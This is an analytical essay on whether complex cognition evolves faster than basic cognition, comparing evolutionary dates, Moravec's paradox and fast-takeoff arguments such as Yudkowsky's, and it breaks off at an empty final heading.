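# Does complex cognition emerge faster than basic cognition? Evidence from evolution and machine learning

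## The claim and the evolutionary timeline behind it

Life on Earth is close to four billion years old. Animals have had nerve cells for perhaps 580 million years, the human lineage separated from that of the chimpanzee around 7 million years ago, and writing is about 5,000 years old. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from these dates that complex cognition generally emerges faster than basic cognition. They argue that evolution took an enormous time to produce creatures that see, move and learn from experience, and then very little time to get from apes to humans who can do mathematics.

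That rule combines three statements that need different evidence. The historical statement is that later cognitive steps took less time than earlier ones. The difficulty statement is that the later steps were easier once the earlier ones were in place. The forecast is that AI which has the basics will soon pass human level. Fossils and genomes provide direct evidence about the historical statement. They provide evidence about difficulty only if a long wait means a hard step, and The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* attributes the long waits to slow changes in the Earth's surface and its oxygen. The forecast also assumes that the same things will be hard and easy for engineers as were for evolution.

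Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", with language "a small veneer" on top. His remark was about difficulty and included no dates. A month later, talking to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Patel recalled it as a claim that getting to the squirrel would be "most of the way to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person. In support, he said that squirrel intelligence arrived right after the Cambrian explosion of animal life, 600 million years ago. Patel had turned a remark about understanding intelligence into one about building it, and used evolutionary timing as evidence. His date is also much too early. The Cambrian began about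 539 million years ago, and squirrels are mammals, which appeared more than 300 million years after that.

### Where basic cognition ends

Basic cognition here means the abilities humans share with many animals: perceiving, moving, navigating, and learning from experience in a changing environment. Complex cognition means abilities that are rare or absent outside humans, such as language, abstract reasoning, mathematics and long-range planning. The essay *A model of intelligence* (2018) lists extreme cases: mathematics, computers, philosophy, long stories about invented worlds, and plans that anticipate the behaviour of millions of people. None of these helped anyone survive in the environment where humans evolved, so natural selection cannot have favoured them directly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates what animals do from what humans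 add, but the additions it names are cooperation and complex social behaviour.

The line between basic and complex cognition is much less clear for abilities in the middle, and planning is the hardest to classify. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, proposes that the first vertebrates could learn by trial and error, attaching expected rewards to places and actions, and that the ability to imagine a course of action before taking it came later, with the first mammals. If he is right, planning a route is a basic ability some 200 million years old, while planning a career or a war is a complex one, and nobody can say exactly where one turns into the other. Tool use is also hard to classify, because chimpanzees and some crows make simple tools, but only humans make tools for making other tools on any scale. The same is true of social reasoning, since Bennett places the ability to model other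 minds in early primates, long before humans. He also warns that his order applies only to the human lineage. An ability that first appeared there in mammals may have evolved separately in birds.

Other writers would draw the line between basic and complex cognition by mechanism instead of by listing abilities. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had used his own timeline to argue that perception and movement are the hard part. Kirsh accepted that a creature with well-tuned senses can do a lot without reasoning, but he thought it would reach a limit without concepts. On that view, the important step is the arrival of concepts, wherever in the animal kingdom it happened.

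Researchers also disagree about when basic cognition began, which affects the arithmetic below. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) contrasts a traditional view, which ties cognition to nervous systems, with broader views that also find it in slime moulds, plants and bacteria. Cognition is nearly as old as life on the broader views, but less than a sixth as old as life on the traditional one.

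### The dates

The oldest dates are the least certain. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago onwards. Biologists can look further back with a molecular clock, which converts the number of genetic differences between living species into years at a rate set using fossils. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* uses this method to date the most recent common ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago, give or take roughly 100 million years.

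Complex cells, the kind with a nucleus that make up animals, plants and fungi, came much later. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, date the last common ancestor of these cells to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* puts it at about 1.78 billion, or 2.05 billion if one disputed fossil is a red alga. Kay and colleagues also find that the ancestors of complex cells acquired an internal skeleton, a system for moving material about and a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, followed by mitochondria (the parts that supply energy) at around 2.2 billion. These results make it hard to maintain Karpathy's claim, in the same conversation with Patel, that "nothing happened" for two billion years before complex cells appeared.

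No known fossil shows when nervous systems first evolved. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* suggests they arose in the late Ediacaran, the geological period that ended about 539 million years ago. The molecular clock in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) suggests a somewhat earlier origin. It dates the common ancestor of jellyfish, insects and vertebrates to between 591 and 578 million years ago, and since all three have nerves, that ancestor probably had them too. Comb jellies also have nerves, but they may have branched off before every other living animal. If they did, nerves either evolved twice or are as old as animals themselves, which is up to 616 million years by the same clock. Most earlier clocks gave older dates for the origin of animals, some more than 900 million years ago. The new dates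 are younger mainly because Carlisle and colleagues revised the fossils used to calibrate the clock, so the dates depend on their interpretation of those fossils.

The date of the split between humans and chimpanzees is unsettled. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) collects 202 molecular estimates published since 1967, which range from 1.3 to 14 million years ago. Textbooks usually give 4 to 6 or 5 to 7 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* narrows the range to 5.5 to 6.3 million. That is too recent if *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil from Chad about 7.2 million years old, belongs on either the human or the chimpanzee branch, because the branches must already have split by then. *Parting ways* also cites a statistical estimate that puts the origin of *Sahelanthropus* itself at 9 million years ago. A working figure of 7 million is a compromise between these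 estimates.

The table lists these dates with conventional round figures for mammals, primates, *Homo sapiens* and writing. All values are in millions of years except the percentages. The last column shows the 7 million years of the hominin stage (hominins are members of the human lineage since the split) divided by the time since each milestone.

| Milestone | Range of estimates | Working date | Gap to next milestone | Hominin stage as share of time since |
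|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 4,330–3,500 | 3,800 | 2,050 | 0.18% |
| Complex cells | 2,050–1,670 | 1,750 | 1,170 | 0.4% |
| First nervous systems | 616–540 | 580 | 70 | 1.2% |
| Vertebrates | 525–495 | 510 | 310 | 1.4% |
| Mammals | about 200 | 200 | 135 | 3.5% |
| Primates | about 65 | 65 | 58 | 11% |
| Human–chimpanzee split | 9–5.5 | 7 | 6.7 | – |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.295 | – |
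| Writing | about 0.005 | 0.005 | – | – |

The hominin stage took about 0.2 per cent of the time counted from the origin of life and 1.2 per cent of the time counted from the first nervous systems, more than six times as much. The choice of starting point matters more than the uncertainty in the dates. With the most extreme dates in the table, the share ranges from 0.13 to 0.26 per cent counting from the origin of life and from 0.9 to 1.7 per cent counting from the first nervous systems, so the two ranges do not overlap.

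About 85 per cent of life's history passed before the first neurons appeared. The smaller figure, a fifth of one per cent, counts as time spent on basic cognition two billion years in which photosynthesis and the machinery of the cell evolved. There is some case for this, because single cells steer towards food and away from harm, which qualifies as cognition on the broad definition. But the claim is usually about animals that see, move and learn, and for those the count should start no earlier than the first nerves. Starting there raises the share to one per cent, which is still small, and starting with the first primates raises it to 11 per cent.

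The gaps between milestones only partly support the historical statement. They get shorter towards the present, but not steadily: vertebrates appeared some 70 million years after nerves, and mammals took another 310 million. The first step may also have been one of the quickest. Westall cites a recent redating of the Moon-forming collision to 4.36 billion years ago, after which the oceans could have been fit for life by 4.34 billion years ago. If the last universal common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, a working cell with about 2,600 kinds of protein had developed from chemistry within roughly 140 million years. Complex cells appeared more than two billion years later.

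The choice of milestones also creates some of the acceleration. A table with three rows in the last 7 million years and none between complex cells and nerves will have short gaps at the end. Bennett's five breakthroughs are a fairer list, because he chose them for the new abilities brains gained. He assigns them to the first animals with a left and a right side, then to early vertebrates, mammals, primates and humans. On the dates above, the gaps are about 65, 310, 135 and 65 million years. The last step, from a primate that can model other minds to a human who can speak, took about as long as the first.

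The human stage looks so short because the usual account starts it at the chimpanzee split. That date is when our lineage separated from that of our closest surviving relatives, and it doesn't mark the appearance of a new ability. By the same reasoning, the human stage would start at the gorilla split and last 10 million years or more if chimpanzees had died out, but it would last well under one million years if Neanderthals had survived.

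### Natural selection and AI training

Organisms pass on their genes with small random changes, and changes that lead to more surviving offspring become common over the generations. The selection pressure on a trait is how strongly it affects the number of surviving offspring. Selection depends only on how many descendants each organism leaves, not on where a change might eventually lead, so a lineage cannot easily pass through a series of worse designs to reach a better one. Animals learn most of what they know during their lifetimes, using brains built by their genes. Patel told Karpathy about an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that selection favors this kind of learning only for skills within a narrow range of importance. Skills that matter enough are better wired in from birth, and skills that matter too little are not worth learning. Karpathy added that the environment must also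 be unpredictable, because otherwise evolution could build in the answers beforehand.

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how to adjust each number to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, receives rewards that depend on the outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded behaviour. Developers measure the amount of calculation used in training, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining used to account for most of it, but that may have changed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that companies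 now use more compute on RL than on pretraining, though he cited Twitter posts as his source. He also thinks RL yields relatively little learning for the compute it uses.

Much of the dispute over the forecast is about how closely AI training corresponds to evolution. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the version of the comparison in which evolution was a slow outer process that built a much faster inner one, the human mind, and AI training will do the same. Sutton objects to the comparison for a different reason. He told Patel that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things, whereas a language model learns from text, which gives it examples of what to do that no animal ever gets. Patel replied that guessing the next word and being corrected is not so different from trial and error. Either way, the text is a product of complex cognition,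 so a language model starts with the last row of the table. It need not acquire abilities in the order that animals did, and it may reach mathematics without ever having had "the basics" that the forecast assumes.

### Human level and human range

"Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and on many tasks these are far apart. The human range on a task runs from an untrained beginner to the best human. It is very wide in chess or mathematics but narrow in walking across a room, because nearly every healthy adult is close to the top. A machine can be above the range on one task and below it on another, as pocket calculators have been for half a century, so it is hard to say when AI as a whole reaches human level.

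The forecast may therefore be about the time an AI system takes to cross the human range on some task, from beginner to champion, or about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level overall to far beyond it. A "fast" or "slow" takeoff refers to the length of this period, but writers differ widely on how many years each term means.

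## The view that perception and movement are the hard part

The best-known argument that perception and movement are the hard part comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that seeing and walking are easy for people but hard for machines, while reasoning is the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec also offered an evolutionary explanation, and most later versions of the view are variations on it.

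### Old skills and a new trick

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Reasoning programs already did their jobs about as well as first-year college students. The robot programs were a shock, as Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot*. The best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Nearly twenty years later, two computers built at Carnegie Mellon could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

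Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about as capable at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. The computer was the same in all three comparisons, so he looked for the explanation in the brain.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who considers the paradox neither true nor useful, quotes the central passage of *Mind Children*. In it, Moravec says the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world. (Current dates for the first nerves suggest a figure closer to 580 million.) He calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because this older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Seeing and walking seem easy, he argues, because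 everyone does them superbly. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people have not mastered it yet. He concludes that it seems difficult only because people do it badly, and is not very difficult in itself.

Moravec's best evidence that people reason badly is arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th unreliable. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec adds in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that rare people gifted at mental calculation are perhaps 100 times faster than average, while computers are millions or billions of times faster. The whole range of human ability in arithmetic is therefore tiny compared with what a machine can do. But arithmetic is an extreme case. Moravec notes in *Robots, After All* (2003) that the computers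 of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks, while the first reasoning and game-playing programs on the same computers only matched individual beginners. This suggests that reasoning is harder for machines than arithmetic.

Moravec's explanation depends on how long evolution has been improving a skill, not on how long the skill took to appear. Eyes could have evolved quickly and then been refined for 500 million years, so the explanation does not need the two billion years of single-celled life that inflate the usual timeline. It implies that matching an animal's vision is hard, which is a narrower conclusion than many people draw from it. It implies little about how hard it is to build vision that is crude but still useful.

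### A forecast in four stages

Moravec thought that robots would retrace the evolution of animal minds, at a rate determined by the speed of computers. To estimate the speed they needed, he compared the retina, a part of the nervous system, with software that does the same job. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Multiplying and rounding up gave him 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole human brain. His 1991 estimate had been 10 trillion.

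The table lists Moravec's four generations of general-purpose robots. The computing power figures are his 1999 estimates, and the last column comes from his early-2000s slides, *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*.

| Stage | What the robot can do | Instructions per second | Date given in 1991 | Date given in the slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Follow fixed programs for simple chores | 5 billion | 2000–2010 | 2020 |
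| Mouse | Learn from reward and punishment | 100 billion | 2010–2020 | around 2030 for mammals |
| Monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation before doing it | 5 trillion | 2020–2030 | no separate date |
| Human | Abstract and reason | 100 trillion | 2030–2040 | by mid-century |

Moravec had already postponed the first date by a decade when he made the slides. His 1999 article predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In April 2026 he gave an interview after about two decades of public silence. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that only his latest robot vacuum cleaner has met the expectations he had in the 1980s. It does one of the four chores and arrived well over a decade after 2010.

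The computing forecast did much better. Gwern Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls his 1988 prediction of about ten trillion operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate". But this success creates a problem for the rest of the theory. Moravec said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain and still could not manage some animal or human skill. Single chips now have roughly that power, and robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. He could answer that he estimated only the computing power needed to run a brain, and that training one takes additional computation, which for current AI is enormous. That answer would save the theory, but he would have to give up the simple rule he used to date the stages.

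The order of the stages is harder to judge. AI can already reason about many things, so it seems to have reached the last stage before the second. But Moravec never thought that reasoning programs would have to wait for robots. In 1991 he expected the conventional AI industry to perfect them separately, and to have "quite superhuman" ones in about 40 years. He did think they would be of little use in the everyday world until a robot supplied them with facts about it. The programs of 1991 had "no shred of common sense", and a medical one might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models learned to avoid that sort of mistake by training on text, without any robot. Moravec didn't foresee this. He had listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s, and Huxiu reports that he was astonished that they passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.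 Even so, he considers AI broadly on schedule.

### Brooks and the timeline

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion from the dates alone in "Intelligence without representation", which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. He dated single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, mammals to 250 million, primates to 120 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. He argued that most of that time went into evolving the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce, so language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once that ability is in place.

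Current estimates place vertebrates, mammals, primates and modern humans later than Brooks did. This strengthens his argument, because it shortens the time between the first primates and modern humans by almost half. But his argument depends on all 3.5 billion years, and about 2.9 billion of them passed before any animal had a nerve cell, so vision and walking can hardly have been evolving then. Moravec's argument is better because it doesn't depend on those early years.

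Brooks built his robots on the same principle. Simple behaviours responded directly to sensor input, and he added further behaviours on top. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his admission that nothing guarantees in advance that useful behaviour will emerge from such parts. Kirsh thought that creatures without concepts would reach a limit. He also argued that concepts make some kinds of perception, learning and control computationally simpler, or even possible. If he is right, progress in abstraction is also progress in perception, and it makes less sense to ask which is harder.

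### Squirrels and cats

More recent versions of the argument use machine learning terms. Mineault and colleagues describe evolution as a "training run" and place human-level abstraction in its last 0.2 per cent. That figure is about right only if the run starts with the first cells, so this version repeats Brooks's argument and has the same weakness, because it counts billions of years before nervous systems existed.

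In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that before anyone worried about controlling AI systems much smarter than people, the field needed at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. His point was that a cat understands the physical world, remembers, and plans its movements, while a language model that writes fluently may do none of this well. When he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, he said his new company would aim to build systems that understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason and plan. Reasoning is on that list, so LeCun does not share Moravec's opinion that it is the easy part. He thinks language models lack both reasoning and an understanding of the physical world.

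Sutton made his remark about the squirrel in reply to Patel, who had argued that researchers should study what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Patel then described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt has so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepted all of this but still called it a small addition to learning by prediction and by trial and error. He gave no measure of how small. If that addition accounts for everything humans can do that squirrels can't, its size matters less than he implied.

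Sutton sees learning as the hard part, more than sight or balance. In the same conversation, Patel remarked that AI systems can solve hard mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but do not keep learning throughout their lives, as all mammals do. Sutton replied that this was Moravec's paradox. His version differs considerably from the original, because a general ability to learn could help with new skills as much as with old ones.

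### Sutskever on learning

Ilya Sutskever drew that consequence in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. To explain why people need so much less practice than AI models, he first considered evolution. He thought there was a "pretty strong case" that evolution had built a lot into human vision, hearing and movement. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but a robot that learns a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person seems far out of reach. All our ancestors needed to move well, he said, so perhaps people are born with an exceptionally good starting point, which researchers call a prior.

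Sutskever also recalled a point he attributed to LeCun, that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He answered that the teenager already has excellent vision before the first lesson. He believed that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. A five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, so evolution might explain this ability too.

Sutskever said a built-in prior probably does not explain people's ability in language, mathematics and coding. He reasoned that when people are reliably good at something that helped their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, such a prior may be responsible. When they also learn well in a field that did not exist until recently, the more likely explanation is that people "might just have better machine learning, period". He presented this as an indication, not proof, and also mentioned the possibility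 that neurons do more computation than researchers think.

This seems to contradict Moravec, who thought people were bad at mathematics, but Moravec compared the speed and accuracy of the finished skill, whereas Sutskever was interested in how much practice it takes. A machine can be much faster and more accurate than people and still need far more practice to learn the skill. Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career.

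If Sutskever is right, part of the human advantage comes from one general method that engineers might discover, and much less of it comes from hundreds of separate refinements that they would have to match one by one. The age of a skill would then be a poor guide to how long it will take to automate. But his test is imperfect, because people use old parts of the brain to do mathematics, even though mathematics itself is recent. Moravec pointed out that people visualise numbers as complex shapes, which is an inefficient way to add but may be a good way to learn geometry. If so, some of the human talent for mathematics comes from the old prior.

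Sutskever himself gave an example of recent abilities that depend on old ones. He remembered reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions, which he thinks humans inherited mostly from earlier mammals, help people judge how well things are going before they know the final result. This is one case recalled from memory, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Moravec's claim that reasoning works only with the support of older mechanisms.

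### Erdil's two conditions

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gives the most careful version of the evolutionary explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil thinks that Moravec captured something important, but that an ability's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

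Erdil begins by comparing the resources used by brains and AI systems. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, about as many as one of Nvidia's H100 chips. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so learning until then takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Leading AI systems already used at least that much compute in 2024, and far more data. If the brain's methods were no better than those of AI systems, the systems would already be superhuman. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, though clearly not for all, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them.

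The genome is far too small to encode finished skills, but evolution can improve the brain's general design and the way it learns. Erdil argues that it will have done so most thoroughly for skills that are old and where being better had a large effect on survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even resistance to antibiotics, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Reasoning beyond the level of a chimpanzee is too new. Communication is old, but selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly, because being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it. Erdil acknowledges that this argument assumes better designs were available. If evolution found the best design early on, the additional time made no difference.

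Erdil proposes low variation between people as a sign of strong, long-lasting selection, since nobody can observe past selection directly. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. These differences also explain why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so chess looks harder than language, and language looks harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the opposite. The comparison has to be between people with equal training, since a chess champion has also practised far more than the average player. That is almost impossible to arrange for seeing and walking, because every healthy adult has practised them for decades. Some of the low variation in these skills may therefore come from practice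 rather than selection. Erdil treats low variation as one signal among many.

From these conditions, and from how much training data exists, he derives a forecast about jobs. He expects AI to automate these kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
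- large parts of senior management, where he expects people to keep the posts for social and legal reasons

Erdil expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work demands dexterity. This group excludes teachers and pharmacists, who work in person but don't need complex physical skills. The forecasts about mathematics and plumbing test his theory, and so far mathematics has gone as he expected. The arrival of fluent chatbots before capable robots doesn't test it, because those chatbots already existed when he wrote this in December 2024.

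### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested this claim. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Researchers have looked only at the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and others that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. That leaves tasks like football, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and web search, which is hard for people and easy for AI. Looking only at these tasks will show a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

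This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, and nobody seems to have done the test he describes. It is a weaker objection to the evolutionary explanation. Any mind would find stock prices hard to predict and tic-tac-toe trivial, so neither can show what evolution did to the human brain. Erdil concedes that human difficulty is at best a weak guide to difficulty for AI, and his conditions do not refer to what researchers find interesting. Nobody has tested Erdil's version either, but a fair test would be to list human abilities by evolutionary age and by how much people vary in them, and then record when machines matched each one.

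Narayanan's second objection is that reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed in closed worlds with complete rules, like chess, and fail outside them. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard, so by their own account reasoning is not easy. Moravec conceded much of this when he wrote that reasoning works only because of the older knowledge beneath it. The remaining disagreement is whether a machine can get that knowledge without a body.

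Language models show that a machine can acquire a great deal of reasoning ability without a body. Gwern Branwen asks, in questions for Moravec that he drafted with an AI prompt, whether this success refutes the idea that human-level intelligence needs a body. It does refute the idea that a machine has to see and walk before it can reason. But people with bodies wrote the text that the models learned from, so the models may have indirectly inherited what evolved perception and movement made possible. Their success is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning is easy to develop from scratch.

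Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth and considered expert reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research "still very much unsolved". AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so in mathematics the first remark is wrong and the second no longer holds. His explanation for the limits of AI has held up better. He suggested that AI improves quickly where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess, and slowly where it does not, as with legal arguments. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for a legal brief. This explanation competes with Moravec's because it accounts for rapid progress in mathematics without reference to evolution.

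His last objection concerns vision, which used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, AI became much better at recognising objects, and people stopped citing vision as an example. Most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. The missing element was the use of graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, the best-known of the new systems, recalls that it needed only two.

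This history partly supports Moravec. He had always said that vision needed far more computing power than reasoning did, and computer vision did improve when that power became cheap. The order was also roughly what he would have expected, since computers were multiplying ten-digit numbers in the 1950s and, by Erdil's account, matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s. But his explanation did not predict when the change would come or how sudden it would be. Narayanan therefore calls it false comfort to assume that robotics will stay difficult for a long time because movement is ancient. Object recognition improved dramatically within a year or two, even though vision had evolved over half a billion years, and robotic movement could improve just as suddenly.

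## The view that AI will pass human level quickly

If abstract reasoning is a thin layer on top of much older abilities, a machine with the older abilities should need only a little more to match a person. It might then need only a little more again to leave people far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued along these lines since at least 2006. His argument has four premises:

1. Hominins became far more capable than other apes within a few million years.
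2. Over that time their brains changed little in design and grew three- to fourfold.
3. Small additions to an already capable system can therefore bring very large gains.
4. AI developers can add as much to their systems within a few years.

Proponents conclude that takeoff will be fast. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the evolutionary evidence in most detail. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds reasons unrelated to evolution. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

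### The evidence from hominins

Yudkowsky asks whether a mind becomes harder to improve as it gets better. If each improvement took ten times as much work as the one before, an AI that redesigned itself would soon stall. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record. The evolution of *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a much smaller brain, into *Homo erectus*. He anticipates the objection that these are just three named fossils and that there may have been less progress between the later two. He replies that brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

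He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species would have nearly caught up with the leader, as with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead. Chimpanzees, for example, would have acquired a simple form of language while hominins were still struggling with grammar. This argument is weaker than the one from fossils, because hominins did have near competitors, including the Neanderthals, until a few tens of thousands of years ago.

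A harder objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in hominins, so that a great deal of evolution happened in a short period. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did become stronger, but he argues that natural selection can build complicated things only slowly. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3 per cent and half a million individuals, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. A mutation that helps only in combination with another cannot spread this way until the other is common. In 300,000 generations, about 340 such mutations could spread one after another, although many more could spread at the same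 time. Yudkowsky says this is why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ.

This is good evidence for the premise that the design changed little. It is weaker evidence that small changes bring large gains in general, because natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, not intelligence itself. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominins competed to mate with the cleverest partner, being slightly cleverer could have helped them far more than it would help a machine working on a scientific problem.

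### Bigger brains or better ones

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that a mutation that made the brain more efficient would have allowed it to shrink and do the same work, freeing energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where people sometimes spend more in total when lamps become more efficient.

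But in 2013 Yudkowsky thought that human intelligence came mostly from better algorithms, not from a larger brain. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement of the brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. The 2025 version puts more emphasis on size. In its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call size the main difference in gross anatomy and describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. This change matters for the forecast because a developer with enough money can buy more hardware at any time, whereas better algorithms have to be discovered first.

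The same growth in hardware has also had very different effects. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had fairly dull results, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander presents this as Yudkowsky's case for a sudden transition, but the difference between the two results is also a reason for caution about the third premise.

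Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by a threshold, which they compare to that of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows. A little more uranium can make the difference. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The analogy shows that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect, but not whether intelligence has a threshold or where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know. Making the next AI model three times larger might be enough to cross it, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research.

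They also concede that language may have been the human threshold, in which case AI might not repeat the jump, because language models have had language and science from the start. Yudkowsky considered a version of this problem in 2013, that if humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate knowledge, that gain might happen only once. He replied that humans may have only just begun to exploit this ability, since people have to explain things to each other, while AIs could copy whole skills. He left open whether further progress of this kind would bring as much as the initial breakthrough.

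Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this premise. Yudkowsky argued that the step from chimpanzee to human proves there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a slower takeoff, replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the abilities in question, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness.

### What developers can add

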